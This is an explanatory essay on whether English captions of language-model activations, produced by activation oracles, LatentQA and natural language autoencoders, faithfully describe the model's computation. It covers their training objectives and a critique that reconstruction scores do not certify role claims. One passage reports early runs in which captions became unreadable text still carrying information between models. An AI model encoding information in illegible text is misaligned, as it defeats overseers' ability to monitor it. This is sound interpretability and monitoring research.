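# Whether Verbal Captions of Model Activations Are Faithful Explanations of What a Model Computes

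## Activations, captions and what it means for a caption to be faithful

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. To produce each word, it computes a long series of intermediate lists of numbers, called activations. Interpretability research tries to work out what activations mean and how they produce the model's output. One newer method trains a second language model to take an activation as input and describe it in English. The description is a caption, the model that writes it is the captioning model, and the model under study is the target model.

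Two families of captioning model come up most often. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) evaluates activation oracles, which answer a researcher's questions about an activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which pair the captioning model with a second network that has to rebuild the activation from the caption alone. Both produce fluent, readable text, but that text may not accurately describe what the target model computes. How accurate it is depends on what an activation is.

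### From text to activations

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers of fixed length, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer does two things at every token position. An attention step brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward step then works on the vector at that position alone. Both steps add their result to the existing vector instead of overwriting it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update at layer ℓ as

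$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MHA}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{FFN}}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activation at one token position after layer ℓ, and the two Δ terms are the contributions of attention and of the feed-forward step. After the last layer, L, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\leq t}) = \text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{LN}(h_L))$$

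LN rescales the vector, the matrix $W_U$ turns it into one score per token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

Gaperon, the model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. A ten-token prompt therefore produces 320 activations, about 1.3 million numbers in all, and a caption of one activation leaves out the other 319. The choice of activation matters a good deal because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The activation at the third token therefore contains nothing from the fourth, and only the last position has access to the whole prompt.

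Why can't a person simply read the 4,096 numbers? The obvious hope is that each unit in the network stands for one thing. Researchers tried this with single neurons and found that they respond to several unrelated things at once, a property known as polysemanticity, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) recount in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis. A network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions if it gives each concept a direction, meaning a pattern spread across many of the numbers, and if only a few concepts are present at any one time. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly so. A single number in the list then takes part in a great many concepts, and its value tells an observer almost nothing. (Sharkey and colleagues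 leave open whether the hypothesis is true at bottom or just useful to work with.)

The model's concepts may also not be human ones. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned to do modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, using a Fourier transform, a strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect. An English caption of a state halfway through that calculation would have had to describe something nobody was looking for.

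### Probes, sparse autoencoders and interventions

Researchers had ways of examining activations before captions existed, and these methods supply most of the independent evidence for checking captions. For example, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude Haiku 3.5, a small production model from Anthropic, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". A person would work this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The model might do the same, or it might have memorised the ending of a similar sentence in its training text. If it does take two steps, an intermediate internal state should represent Texas.

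A probe is a small classifier that predicts a chosen property from an activation. To look for Texas, a researcher could collect activations from thousands of prompts that mention American cities, label each one with the right state, and train the probe on the pairs. If the probe then predicts the right state on new prompts, the activations contain that information. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the simplest version, in which the classifier is a linear function of the activation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says probing has since produced a rich catalogue of the information present in activations, but urges care about what to conclude from its presence. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) had already listed the method's correlational nature among the standard criticisms of probing. For example,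 a probe might find Texas just as easily when the prompt asks for the population of Dallas, even though the model may not use the state to answer.

A probe finds only what its designer thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from the other end. It is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i \, d_i$$

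The $d_i$ are the learned directions, called features, the $f_i$ are their strengths (nearly all zero for any given activation), and $b$ is a constant. Training rewards accurate reconstruction from few active features. It does not reward readability, as Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, so a person or another model has to name the features afterwards, usually by looking at the texts on which each one is most active. Such a name describes what activates the feature, not what the feature does later in the network. Sharkey and colleagues treat these as separate halves of a functional description. The reconstruction also loses a lot of information. In one experiment Sharkey and colleagues cite, replacing activations in GPT-4 with the output of a dictionary of 16 million features made the model's predictions only as good as those of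 a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

In an intervention, a researcher tests what a state does by changing an activation partway through a run, letting the remaining layers compute as usual, and looking at what happens to the output. For the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues first used a replacement model to form a hypothesis about what to change. This model is a relative of the SAE with 30 million features, and it approximately reproduces Claude's internal computation. They traced which features drove which others and found groups they labelled "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The "Dallas" group fed "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together fed "say Austin".

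That diagram describes the replacement model, so the researchers then tested it in Claude itself, using labels and groupings they had fixed in advance. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and Claude named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, Claude produced completions that were not capitals. They also ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the California features. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features, Claude answered "Sacramento".

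This is about as good as current evidence for an internal step gets. Šekrst and Geld use it as their benchmark because the check is separate from the explanation and could have contradicted it. If the so-called Texas features had tracked city size, for example, there would have been no reason for the swap to produce Sacramento in particular.

This example has limits. The features belong to the replacement model, but the answer came from Claude. Lindsey and colleagues found that the two-step route exists alongside a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, so the Texas state accounts for only part of the computation. They also estimate that their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try. Finally, the "Texas state" is a group of features. The full activation at that position contains much more, and a captioning model receives all of it.

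### Four kinds of claim in one caption

Suppose a captioning model receives an activation from the end of the Dallas prompt and writes the following (the caption is invented):

> The text asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Texas is active at this point and leads the model to answer Austin. The model believes it is taking a geography quiz and wants to show what it knows.

It reads as a single smooth account. It contains four different kinds of claim, and they need very different evidence.

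| Kind of claim | Wording in the caption | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| What the input said | "asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas" | The prompt itself |
| What the state represents | "Texas is active" | Probes or features, compared across many prompts |
| What role the state plays | "leads the model to answer Austin" | Interventions that change the state |
| What the model believes or intends | "believes it is taking a geography quiz and wants to show what it knows" | Indirect evidence from many situations; no direct observation |

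Anyone with the prompt can check the claim about the input in a few seconds, because the check doesn't use the activation. For the same reason, finding that the claim is correct does not by itself show that the information came from the activation.

The claim that the state represents Texas is hard to establish because several things usually vary together. Šekrst and Geld describe a state that becomes active whenever a prompt mentions Dallas, Houston or El Paso. It could represent Texas, just those three cities, or large cities in the southern United States. More prompts of the same sort will not distinguish between these readings, but prompts about Atlanta, a large southern city outside Texas, or about a Texan village would help.

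Even if a caption is right that "Texas is active", Texas may not be what leads to "Austin". In the population question above, for example, Texas may be present but unused. "Texas is what leads to Austin" is a role claim, which means it attributes to the activation a particular part in producing the output. It implies a prediction about what happens when someone alters the state, and the swap to California tested that prediction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes testability by interventions in its definition of a mechanistic explanation. It counts linear probes and natural-language rationales as useful clues, but not as explanations on their own.

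The last sentence of the caption is the hardest to verify. Suppose researchers found a state that differs between quiz-like prompts and ordinary ones, altered it, and saw the answers become less like quiz answers. This would show that the state affects the style of the answer, but not that it is a belief about being in a quiz, since altering a state that merely registers the word "Fact" and a colon at the start of the prompt could have the same effect. Šekrst and Geld make this argument about the experiments in the NLA paper, saying that a belief, a representation of the task instructions and a disposition towards certain outputs would all respond alike to the intervention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a model's underlying beliefs are unobservable, and instead check whether captions shift in the expected direction when circumstances change.

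### Faithfulness and plausibility

The standard terms for judging explanations of this kind predate activation captions by several years. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Earlier work had often conflated the two, but an explanation can have either without the other. Their example resembles activation captioning in that a separate component, trained on explanations that people supplied, writes a textual explanation of a model's decision. The component learns to produce text that people find sensible, but nothing in this setup guarantees that the text matches what the model did.

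Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human evaluators cannot rate an explanation's faithfulness, because if they already knew how the model worked they would not need the explanation. They rate its plausibility instead. An explanation's usefulness doesn't establish its faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in the input as the supposed reasons for a decision. It highlights random content words when the decision is correct and random punctuation when the decision is wrong. Users would soon do better with this system than without it, because explanations that look silly would warn them off the wrong answers, yet every explanation would be false by design. In another of their examples, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation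 may be the worst outcome in that case. Their follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue.

Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness was meant for explanations of whole decisions, but a caption describes one internal state. Šekrst and Geld adapt the definition so that an explanation of a state is faithful when the state actually plays the role in producing the output that the explanation attributes to it. On this definition, a caption that consisted only of "Texas is active" would be true or false, but it could hardly be called faithful or unfaithful, because it attributes no role to the state.

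The Dallas prompt shows that a caption's plausibility is weak evidence that it is faithful. One caption might describe the model as recalling that Austin goes with Dallas, and another as working out the state and then its capital. Both are easy to believe. People will probably favor the two-step version because they would answer that way themselves, but that isn't evidence of how the model does it. Researchers needed interventions to show that Claude does go through Texas, and the same study found that Claude also uses the direct association between Dallas and Austin in parallel.

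The two-step caption is mostly faithful, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness should be judged by degree in this way. An explanation approximates a process and loses information, so the two will always diverge on some inputs, and a yes-or-no standard would eventually reject every method. They propose assessing how faithful an explanation is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs, down to a single input. Šekrst and Geld also treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, and suggest measuring it by the share of an explanation's predictions about altered states that turn out right. By that measure, the two-step caption does well on the Dallas prompt, but less well if it is read as a complete explanation. It gets no credit yet for prompts on which nobody has run the test.

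Very few captions have been tested in any such way. Researchers instead grade an activation oracle by whether its answers match answers they already know, and an NLA by how closely its second network can rebuild the original activation. These scores do carry information. If a network can recover most of an activation from a caption, the caption must contain a good deal about that activation in some form. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training does not explicitly reward faithfulness, but they report that captions became more informative as training went on. Šekrst and Geld reply that reconstruction does not test claims about an activation's role in the output. It remains unsettled whether success at generating captions, or at reconstructing activations from them, gives any reason to believe the captions' claims about that role, or about what the model believes and intends.

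## How captions are generated from activations

A language model normally takes tokens as input, so every captioning method needs a way to feed it an activation. The method must also get the model to write something informative about that activation. The earliest methods relied on abilities the model already had. Later methods train the model, and they differ most in what the training rewards.

### Patching without training

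Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, get descriptions of activations from a language model without training it for the task. They run the target model on a text and copy the activation at one layer and one position. They then write a second prompt meant to draw out what they want to know, such as "Tell me facts about X", and run a model on that. When this second run reaches a chosen layer, they overwrite the activation at X with the copied one and let the remaining layers carry on as usual. Whatever the model writes next is the caption. The overwriting step is

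$$\bar{h}_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f(h_i^{\ell})$$

Here $h_i^{\ell}$ is the activation copied from layer ℓ and position i of the first run, and $\bar{h}_{i^*}^{\ell^*}$ is the activation it replaces at layer ℓ* and position i* of the second run. In the simplest case, f leaves the activation unchanged. If the second run uses a different model, such as a larger one that writes better descriptions, f may need to convert the activation.

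The second prompt determines the kind of caption produced. "The capital of X is" produces a single attribute, while a prompt built from examples of short descriptions produces a description of whatever X refers to. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used the method to caption the last token of "Alexander the Great" at successive layers of a model. The captions from early layers were about Great Britain, those from later layers were about the Great Depression, and those from layers after that were about Alexander.

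They also warn that the layers after the patch can add information that the activation didn't contain. Suppose a researcher takes the activation for Texas from the Dallas prompt, patches it into "The capital of X is", and gets "Austin". The activation may have held nothing about Austin, since the later layers can retrieve a state's capital once they have the state. But nothing else from the original text can affect the answer, because the second run has no access to that text.

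SelfIE, which Chen, Vondrick and Mao published in the same year, also inserts an activation into a prompt and has an existing model interpret it. Neither method trains the model to write good captions. The inserted activation is also unlike the inputs the model was trained on, and sometimes the model can't interpret it. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took an activation from deep inside a model and gave it to a copy of that model in place of an ordinary token, the copy wrote nonsense.

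### Training on questions and answers

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) train the captioning model on examples that each consist of activations, a question and an answer. According to Barez and colleagues, a proprietary language model writes a "control prompt" meant to give the target model some attribute, along with a question and answer about that attribute. A control prompt might tell the target model to talk like a pirate, and the question might be about the assistant's tone. Pan and colleagues run the target model on the control prompt and record its activations.

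The captioning model receives the activations and the question, but not the control prompt. Training adjusts it so that the written answer becomes more probable, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{QA}} = -\sum_t \log p(a_t \mid a_{<t}, q, h)$$

where h stands for the activations, q is the question, $a_t$ is the answer's t-th token and $a_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before it. The loss is small when the captioning model gives each token of the written answer a high probability.

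The right answer in training describes the control prompt. The method assumes that the activations reflect this answer, and nobody examines them to determine what the answer should be. If the target model did not follow the instruction to talk like a pirate, training would still reward the captioning model for outputting "pirate". The conference version of *LatentQA* fairly describes the dataset as "pseudo-labeled".

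Activation oracles extend the same idea to more kinds of question. Karvonen and colleagues give the oracle a prompt that states which layer the activations come from, then has one placeholder token (a question mark) for each activation, then asks the question. Early in the oracle's own computation, they add each activation to the vector at its placeholder:

$$h_i' = h_i + \|h_i\| \cdot \frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}$$

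Here $h_i$ is the oracle's own vector at placeholder i, $v_i$ is the activation from the target model, and double bars denote length. The formula rescales the incoming activation to match the length of the vector already there. This lets the oracle accept activations from any layer, and differences between activations or SAE features, without adjusting the scale each time. Pan and colleagues had replaced the placeholder's vector, but Karvonen and colleagues found that replacement made the oracle's activations grow excessively during training.

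Their training set has about a million examples of three types:

- **Questions about system prompts.** These come from Pan and colleagues' dataset. The activations may come from the instructions themselves, or only from the conversation that follows, in which case the oracle has to pick up traces that attention carried forward. In Anthropic's summary of the method, a model that can read the system prompt writes the answers.
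- **Yes-or-no classification.** Karvonen and colleagues turned seven existing datasets into questions such as "Is this sentiment positive?" or "Is this statement true?"
- **Predicting the surrounding text.** The oracle receives activations from a run of 1 to 20 tokens and has to produce the 1 to 20 tokens before or after it. Any text can supply examples, so nobody needs to write labels.

In all three tasks, the correct answer is a fact about a text or about the world. For the question "Is this statement true?", the label comes from a fact-checking dataset, so the oracle is rewarded for the correct verdict even if the target model represented a false statement as true. The prediction task likewise uses the words that came next in the text, whatever the target model predicted. These tasks reward reading the target's state only to the extent that the state contains the answer. It often will,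 because a model has to keep track of earlier text to predict what follows well, but the training includes no test of whether it does.

Karvonen and colleagues note that they never train the oracle to express uncertainty, so it frequently gives an answer even when its confidence is low.

The researchers train only a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter. For Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, this took 10 hours on one H100 graphics processor. Adding more kinds of task generally improved results, but *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) criticizes both the LatentQA dataset and the text-prediction task. It proposes a better set of conversations, text that the target model wrote itself, activations from several layers and positions at once, and a stronger injection of those activations. It expects the largest gains to come from a better version of the task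 that needs no labels.

Labels can also come from interventions. Karvonen and colleagues mention work by Li and colleagues (2025), who train models to explain the effects of activation patching, which swaps one activation for another. Each label is the measured result of an experiment on the target model, so training penalizes a captioning model that gets the activation's role wrong. This is the most direct way to train for true claims about an activation's role, but someone has to run the experiments first, and the training covers only the kinds of experiment they ran.

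### Routing answers through a list of concepts

An activation oracle's answer comes with no indication of what in the activation led to it. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, try to fix this by putting a narrow channel between the activation and the model that answers. An encoder turns each activation into a short list of active concepts, and a decoder, which is a copy of the target model with a LoRA adapter, answers questions from the list. The encoder computes

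$$h' = W_{\text{emb}}\,\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}})$$

The encoder uses the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ and the constants $b_{\text{enc}}$ to score how strongly the activation h expresses each concept in a dictionary of 32,768. TopK keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The matrix $W_{\text{emb}}$ then turns these scores into a vector that the decoder receives instead of the original activation. Because the encoder doesn't receive the question, it can't select concepts to suit a particular answer and has to select ones that are useful for many questions.

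Training has two stages. In the first, Huang and colleagues cut passages of web text into three consecutive segments of 16 tokens. The target model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reads the first two. The encoder compresses the activations from the middle segment, and the decoder predicts the last segment from these compressed activations. They train the encoder and decoder together, with the same kind of loss as in LatentQA. They also tried training the decoder to match the target model's own predictions instead of the real text, which would have tied the training signal more closely to the model. The results were similar but slightly worse, so they kept training on the real text.

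Many concepts fell out of use during training. In one run, nearly a third of them stopped appearing among the top 16 for any token. Huang and colleagues added a second loss term that pushes unused concepts back towards activations they nearly match.

For the second stage they freeze the encoder and train the decoder on questions about what the target model has assumed about a user, such as the user's marital status or employment. The labels are better than LatentQA's because the dataset's creators asked the target model several questions about each dialogue and kept only the dialogues where its replies were consistent with the supposed assumption. Dialogues where the cue had no effect on the model would therefore tend to be removed. This ties the labels to the target model's behaviour, but not to the steps that produced it.

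The narrow channel lets a researcher look up which concepts were active for a given answer. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the system message implies that the user is male, and the relevant concepts include one for the name "Jeff" and one for "Luis". These show the sort of evidence the decoder had. But the concept names come from an automated procedure that looks at the texts where each concept is most active, so they have the same limits as the names of SAE features. The list also shows only what reached the decoder, not what the target model did with those concepts.

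### Natural language autoencoders

All of this training requires known answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues regard this as the core limitation of supervised methods, because researchers can only use cases where they can find out what an activation contains. An NLA avoids the problem by using the original activation as the target. A second network, the reconstructor, rebuilds the activation from the caption, and both networks learn from the distance between the rebuilt version and the original.

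The captioning model is a full copy of the target model. It receives a fixed prompt that describes it as a researcher examining a vector from a language model, with instructions to write four or five snippets of text describing the vector. The prompt contains a special placeholder token. The activation replaces this token's embedding, the vector that represents the token before the first layer.

The researchers first multiply the activation by a fixed constant. In the open models they tested, the best constant made the vector much longer than an ordinary embedding. They guess that a long vector passes through the early layers nearly unchanged until it reaches layers that normally process activations of that kind. They haven't studied this closely, but the choice of constant affects the results.

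The captioning model then writes its caption one token at a time, up to about 500 tokens. It picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so running it twice on the same activation usually gives different captions.

The reconstructor is a copy of the target model cut off after layer ℓ, the layer the activation came from. It receives the caption inside another fixed prompt, which presents the caption as a summary of a text. An affine map then multiplies the vector at the prompt's final token by a learned matrix and adds a learned constant vector. Šekrst and Geld explain that the map is needed to convert the model's state after processing a prompt with a description in it into its state when it processed the original text.

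### The loss and the reconstruction score

Writing C for the captioning model and R for the reconstructor, the two are trained to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi, \theta) = \mathbb{E}_{h_\ell \sim \mathcal{H}} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim C_\phi(\cdot \mid h_\ell)} \left[ \| h_\ell - R_\theta(z) \|_2^2 \right]$$

- $h_\ell$ is an activation from layer ℓ of the target model, and $\mathcal{H}$ is the collection of such activations that the researchers gather by running the target model on a large body of text.
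- z is a caption, and $C_\phi(\cdot \mid h_\ell)$ is the captioning model's probability distribution over captions for that activation.
- $R_\theta(z)$ is the vector that the reconstructor produces from the caption.
- φ and θ are the adjustable weights of the captioning model and the reconstructor.
- $\|\cdot\|_2^2$ is squared distance: subtract the vectors number by number, square the differences and add them up.
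- Each $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, one over activations and one over the captions that the model might write for each of them.

The formula compares vectors. The caption appears in it only as the output of C and the input to R, and Fraser-Taliante and colleagues state that nothing in the objective requires the caption to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation.

Squared distance is hard to interpret on its own, so they report the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

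$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h_\ell \sim \mathcal{H}} \, \| h_\ell - \bar{h}_\ell \|_2^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}_\ell$ is the average activation, so the denominator is the error of a reconstructor that outputs this average for every caption. Such a reconstructor scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

The researchers rescale every activation to length 1, which makes the denominator of FVE equal to 1 minus the squared length of the average activation. If that squared length were 0.4 (an invented figure), the denominator would be 0.6, and an NLA with an average error of 0.18 would have an FVE of 1 − 0.18/0.6, or 0.7. The remaining 30 per cent of the variance could be noise, or it could be what a researcher most wanted to know. FVE is also an average over many activations, so an NLA can score well and still reconstruct a few of them very badly.

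### Why the two halves learn differently

Training the reconstructor is ordinary regression. The input is the caption, and the correct output is the original activation. The reconstructor's output changes smoothly as its weights change, so the training program can calculate how a small change to each weight would affect the error and adjust all the weights accordingly.

This doesn't work for the captioning model, because a caption is made of discrete words. A small change in the weights φ makes "Texas" slightly more probable and "Oklahoma" slightly less so, but a caption that has already been generated contains one or the other, with no point in between at which to measure the error. The weights affect the loss only through the probabilities of different captions.

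That is the standard setting for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and learns from a score. The score, or reward, is the negative of the reconstruction error:

$$r(h_\ell, z) = -\| h_\ell - R_\theta(z) \|_2^2$$

The training program can estimate how to raise the average reward from sampled captions alone, using the identity

$$\nabla_\phi \, \mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}\left[ r(h_\ell, z) \, \nabla_\phi \log C_\phi(z \mid h_\ell) \right]$$

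in which $\nabla_\phi$ means the direction of change in the weights φ that increases the quantity after it fastest. Only the probability of the caption needs differentiating, never the caption itself. For the open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use an algorithm called GRPO, which writes several captions for the same activation and compares them with one another. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, follow the same recipe on Qwen3-8B with eight captions per activation. If the eight have an average error of 0.3, a caption with an error of 0.2 becomes more probable and one with an error of 0.4 becomes less so.

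Training rewards each caption as a whole, so if a caption with five statements scores well, all five become more likely, including any that contributed nothing to the reconstruction. Over many samples, the useful statements should gain more than the useless ones, but the signal for any single statement is weak.

Training updates both models on every batch. In each step, the captioning model's update uses the reconstructor to score captions and treats it as fixed, while the reconstructor trains on those captions. A good caption is therefore one that the current reconstructor can use, and the reconstructor keeps adapting to the captioning model's current style.

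### The warm start and the KL penalty

Two untrained copies of the target model are a poor starting point because the captioning model initially writes nonsense. In some early runs without any preparation, the captions degenerated into garbled text even as FVE rose, because the text carried information between the two models in a form no reader could follow.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut off texts at random points and record the target model's activation at the last token. They then ask Claude Opus 4.5 to summarize the same truncated text. The captioning model learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.

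Claude is told that a language model has to predict what comes next in a text, and is asked for the four or five features most important for that prediction, with a focus on what the model "must be 'thinking about'" where the text ends. Claude never receives the activation, so it guesses from the text alone what the other model might be doing. In the example provided, a passage about Korean history breaks off partway through the name "Annals of the Joseon Dynasty". Claude writes that the name has to be completed, that the passage keeps to the style of a formal chronicle, and that quoted dialogue from a cabinet meeting is likely to follow.

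These guesses are sensible, and most may well be right, but they teach the captioning model to write about what a model expects and attends to before reconstruction has played any part in its training. The researchers admit that the prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. They tried to limit these by using mostly ordinary text rather than conversations, so that Claude would have no assistant's personality to speculate about, but they didn't study the matter carefully. At the end of training, the captions still have the short paragraphs and topic headings of Claude's summaries. Captions that describe the model's expectations are at least partly following this format, so their use of it shouldn't be taken as a discovery about the model.

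FVE is typically around 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start. Joint training then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8 in the NLAs the paper evaluates.

A KL penalty stops the captions from drifting too far during the joint training. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and is zero when they are identical. With the penalty, the captioning model maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim C_\phi(\cdot \mid h_\ell)}\left[r(h_\ell, z)\right] - \lambda \, D_{\text{KL}}\!\left( C_\phi(\cdot \mid h_\ell) \,\|\, C_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid h_\ell) \right)$$

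where $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model and λ sets how heavily departures from it count. Bazzani and Mossing use a λ of 0.01 and take as the reference the model as it stood when the run began, which for a standard NLA means just after the warm start. Garbled text is very improbable under that model, so it is expensive. A fluent falsehood of the kind the warm-started model might well have written costs very little.

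Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also take the logarithm of the error when they compute the reward. They introduced this because one open model, Gemma-3-27B, occasionally produced activations of enormous length, which led to enormous errors. They now rescale every activation, so the logarithm is no longer needed for that purpose. Informal tests suggest that removing it slows training but gives better-written captions for the same FVE.

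NLAs therefore take a lot of compute to train. FVE rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain of the same size takes several times as much training as the one before. Raising it from 0.38 to 0.71 for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, or about 576 processor-hours. Karvonen and colleagues trained an activation oracle for a model more than twice that size in 90 hours on a newer type of processor.

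It is also unclear how much of this training teaches the captioning model to read activations in general. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took captioning models from several stages of NLA training and trained them further on Pan and colleagues' questions, which turned them into activation oracles. All of them did better than a copy of the target model trained only on the questions. But more reinforcement learning did not reliably help, and sometimes the model that had only been through the warm start did best. Training a model to reproduce the text before an activation often prepared it about as well and took less compute.

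### Other versions of the autoencoder

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that Chalnev independently arrived at much the same design. It pairs a captioning model with a reconstructor and uses a supervised warm start, followed by reinforcement learning on reconstruction with a KL penalty. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had proposed something similar in 2023 under the name "Consistency Lens". According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev's captions were specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as a sign that the cycle from activation to text and back was working, not as evidence that the descriptions were good.

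Other researchers have changed the captioning model's input. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) give an NLA the difference between a fine-tuned model's activation and the original model's, so that the caption describes what the fine-tuning changed. They also continue the reinforcement learning on such differences. Bazzani and Mossing give the captioning model activations from 28 layers at once, along with a learned blend of activations from earlier positions, but the reconstructor still has to recover only the activation from layer 24. They suggest that captions may omit useful information from the other layers and positions if it doesn't help reconstruct that activation.

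Bazzani and Mossing also change the reward, and theirs is the only NLA here with a reward for saying true things. After the normal training they add 50 more rounds in which Claude Opus 4.8 grades each caption from 1 to 9 for accuracy. The grader receives the text that led up to the activation and four sampled continuations of it. The new term in the reward is

$$\beta \, \frac{s - 5}{4}$$

where s is the grade. A grade of 5 adds nothing, a higher one adds to the reward and a lower one subtracts from it. They choose β so that this term accounts for about half the variation in the total reward. When they tried applying the term throughout training, the captions made fewer false claims, but mostly by becoming vaguer.

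The grader is instructed to check statements about the text against the text, and statements about what will come next against the sampled continuations. Claims it can't check, including those about the model's inner state, "earn nothing and cost nothing". This rule is reasonable, since a grader with no access to the target model's computation could only reward claims about it for sounding right. But it means the added reward neither rewards nor penalizes role claims.

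### What each method rewards

| Method | Training signal | Does the signal reward truth about the target's computation? |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes and SelfIE | None | No |
| LatentQA | Match answers that a language model wrote about the control prompt | No. It rewards truth about the prompt, on the assumption that the activation reflects it |
| Activation oracles | The same, plus classification labels and the surrounding text | No. It rewards truth about texts and the world |
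| Predictive concept decoders | Predict web text, then answer questions about the target's assumptions | Partly. The questions use labels checked against the target's behaviour, but not against its internal steps |
| Training on patching effects (Li and colleagues) | Match the measured result of an intervention | Yes, for the kinds of intervention in the training data |
| NLAs | Make the activation recoverable from the caption, and stay close to a reference model | No. A true claim about the computation earns reward only if it helps the reconstructor |
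| NLAs with Bazzani and Mossing's accuracy reward | The same, plus a grade for claims about the text and its continuations | No. Claims about the model's inner state earn no credit for being true |

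## Why an activation can be reconstructed from a false caption

Šekrst and Geld argue that accurate reconstruction cannot certify what a caption says about the activation's role in the computation. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To rebuild an activation, the reconstructor needs only a text that picks out that activation from the others.
2. A text can pick out an activation and still misdescribe what the activation does.
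3. A caption can therefore get a high reconstruction score with a false account of the activation's role, so the score does not certify the account.

The loss compares only vectors, so a caption can score well by identifying the activation, even if what it says is false. The identification can be approximate, since a caption that fits a few dozen similar activations still lets the reconstructor get fairly close to any of them.

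The premise about misdescription needs more support, which Šekrst and Geld provide by dividing the claims in a caption into two kinds. Identifying claims, such as "the text mentions Dallas", help to pick out which activation occurred. The rest are role claims, which they call characterizing clauses. They think reconstruction can support identifying claims but doesn't test role claims.

### A caption with and without its role claim

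Šekrst and Geld's main example is an invented NLA-style caption that describes a state as firing on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as "the model deciding to soften bad news". The reconstructor can roughly locate the activation from the part about apologetic words. Šekrst and Geld then ask how the score would change if the claim about the state's role were deleted or replaced with a false one. They begin with the limiting case, in which the role claim adds nothing to the reconstruction.

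| Role claim in the caption | Reconstruction score | What should happen if a researcher suppresses the state |
|---|---|---|
| "the model deciding to soften bad news" | High | The model delivers bad news more bluntly |
| None | Just as high | No prediction |
| The model is estimating the reader's social class | Just as high, if the new wording leaves the rebuilt vector in place | The model adapts less to the reader's class |

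An intervention would distinguish these captions. If it made the model blunter, the original role claim would pass the test and the false one would fail. The reconstruction score can't distinguish them because it doesn't depend on what any of them predicts.

Changing a caption's wording will usually move the rebuilt vector a little. "Social class" is probably some distance from anything to do with apologies, so that falsehood might well lower the score. Falsehoods closer to the truth are more of a problem. A caption might say that the model was apologising for its own mistake, or that it was copying the tone of a rejection letter. Both involve apologetic language and would probably produce a similar vector, but they describe different roles.

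*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* offers a conjecture about why an activation can be reconstructed from a false caption. Two captions that differ in a single claim have nearly the same text, so a reconstructor that responds smoothly to its input will produce nearly the same vector from both. Reconstruction training also never compares a caption with a false alternative, so it doesn't reward the captioning model for ruling out the alternative.

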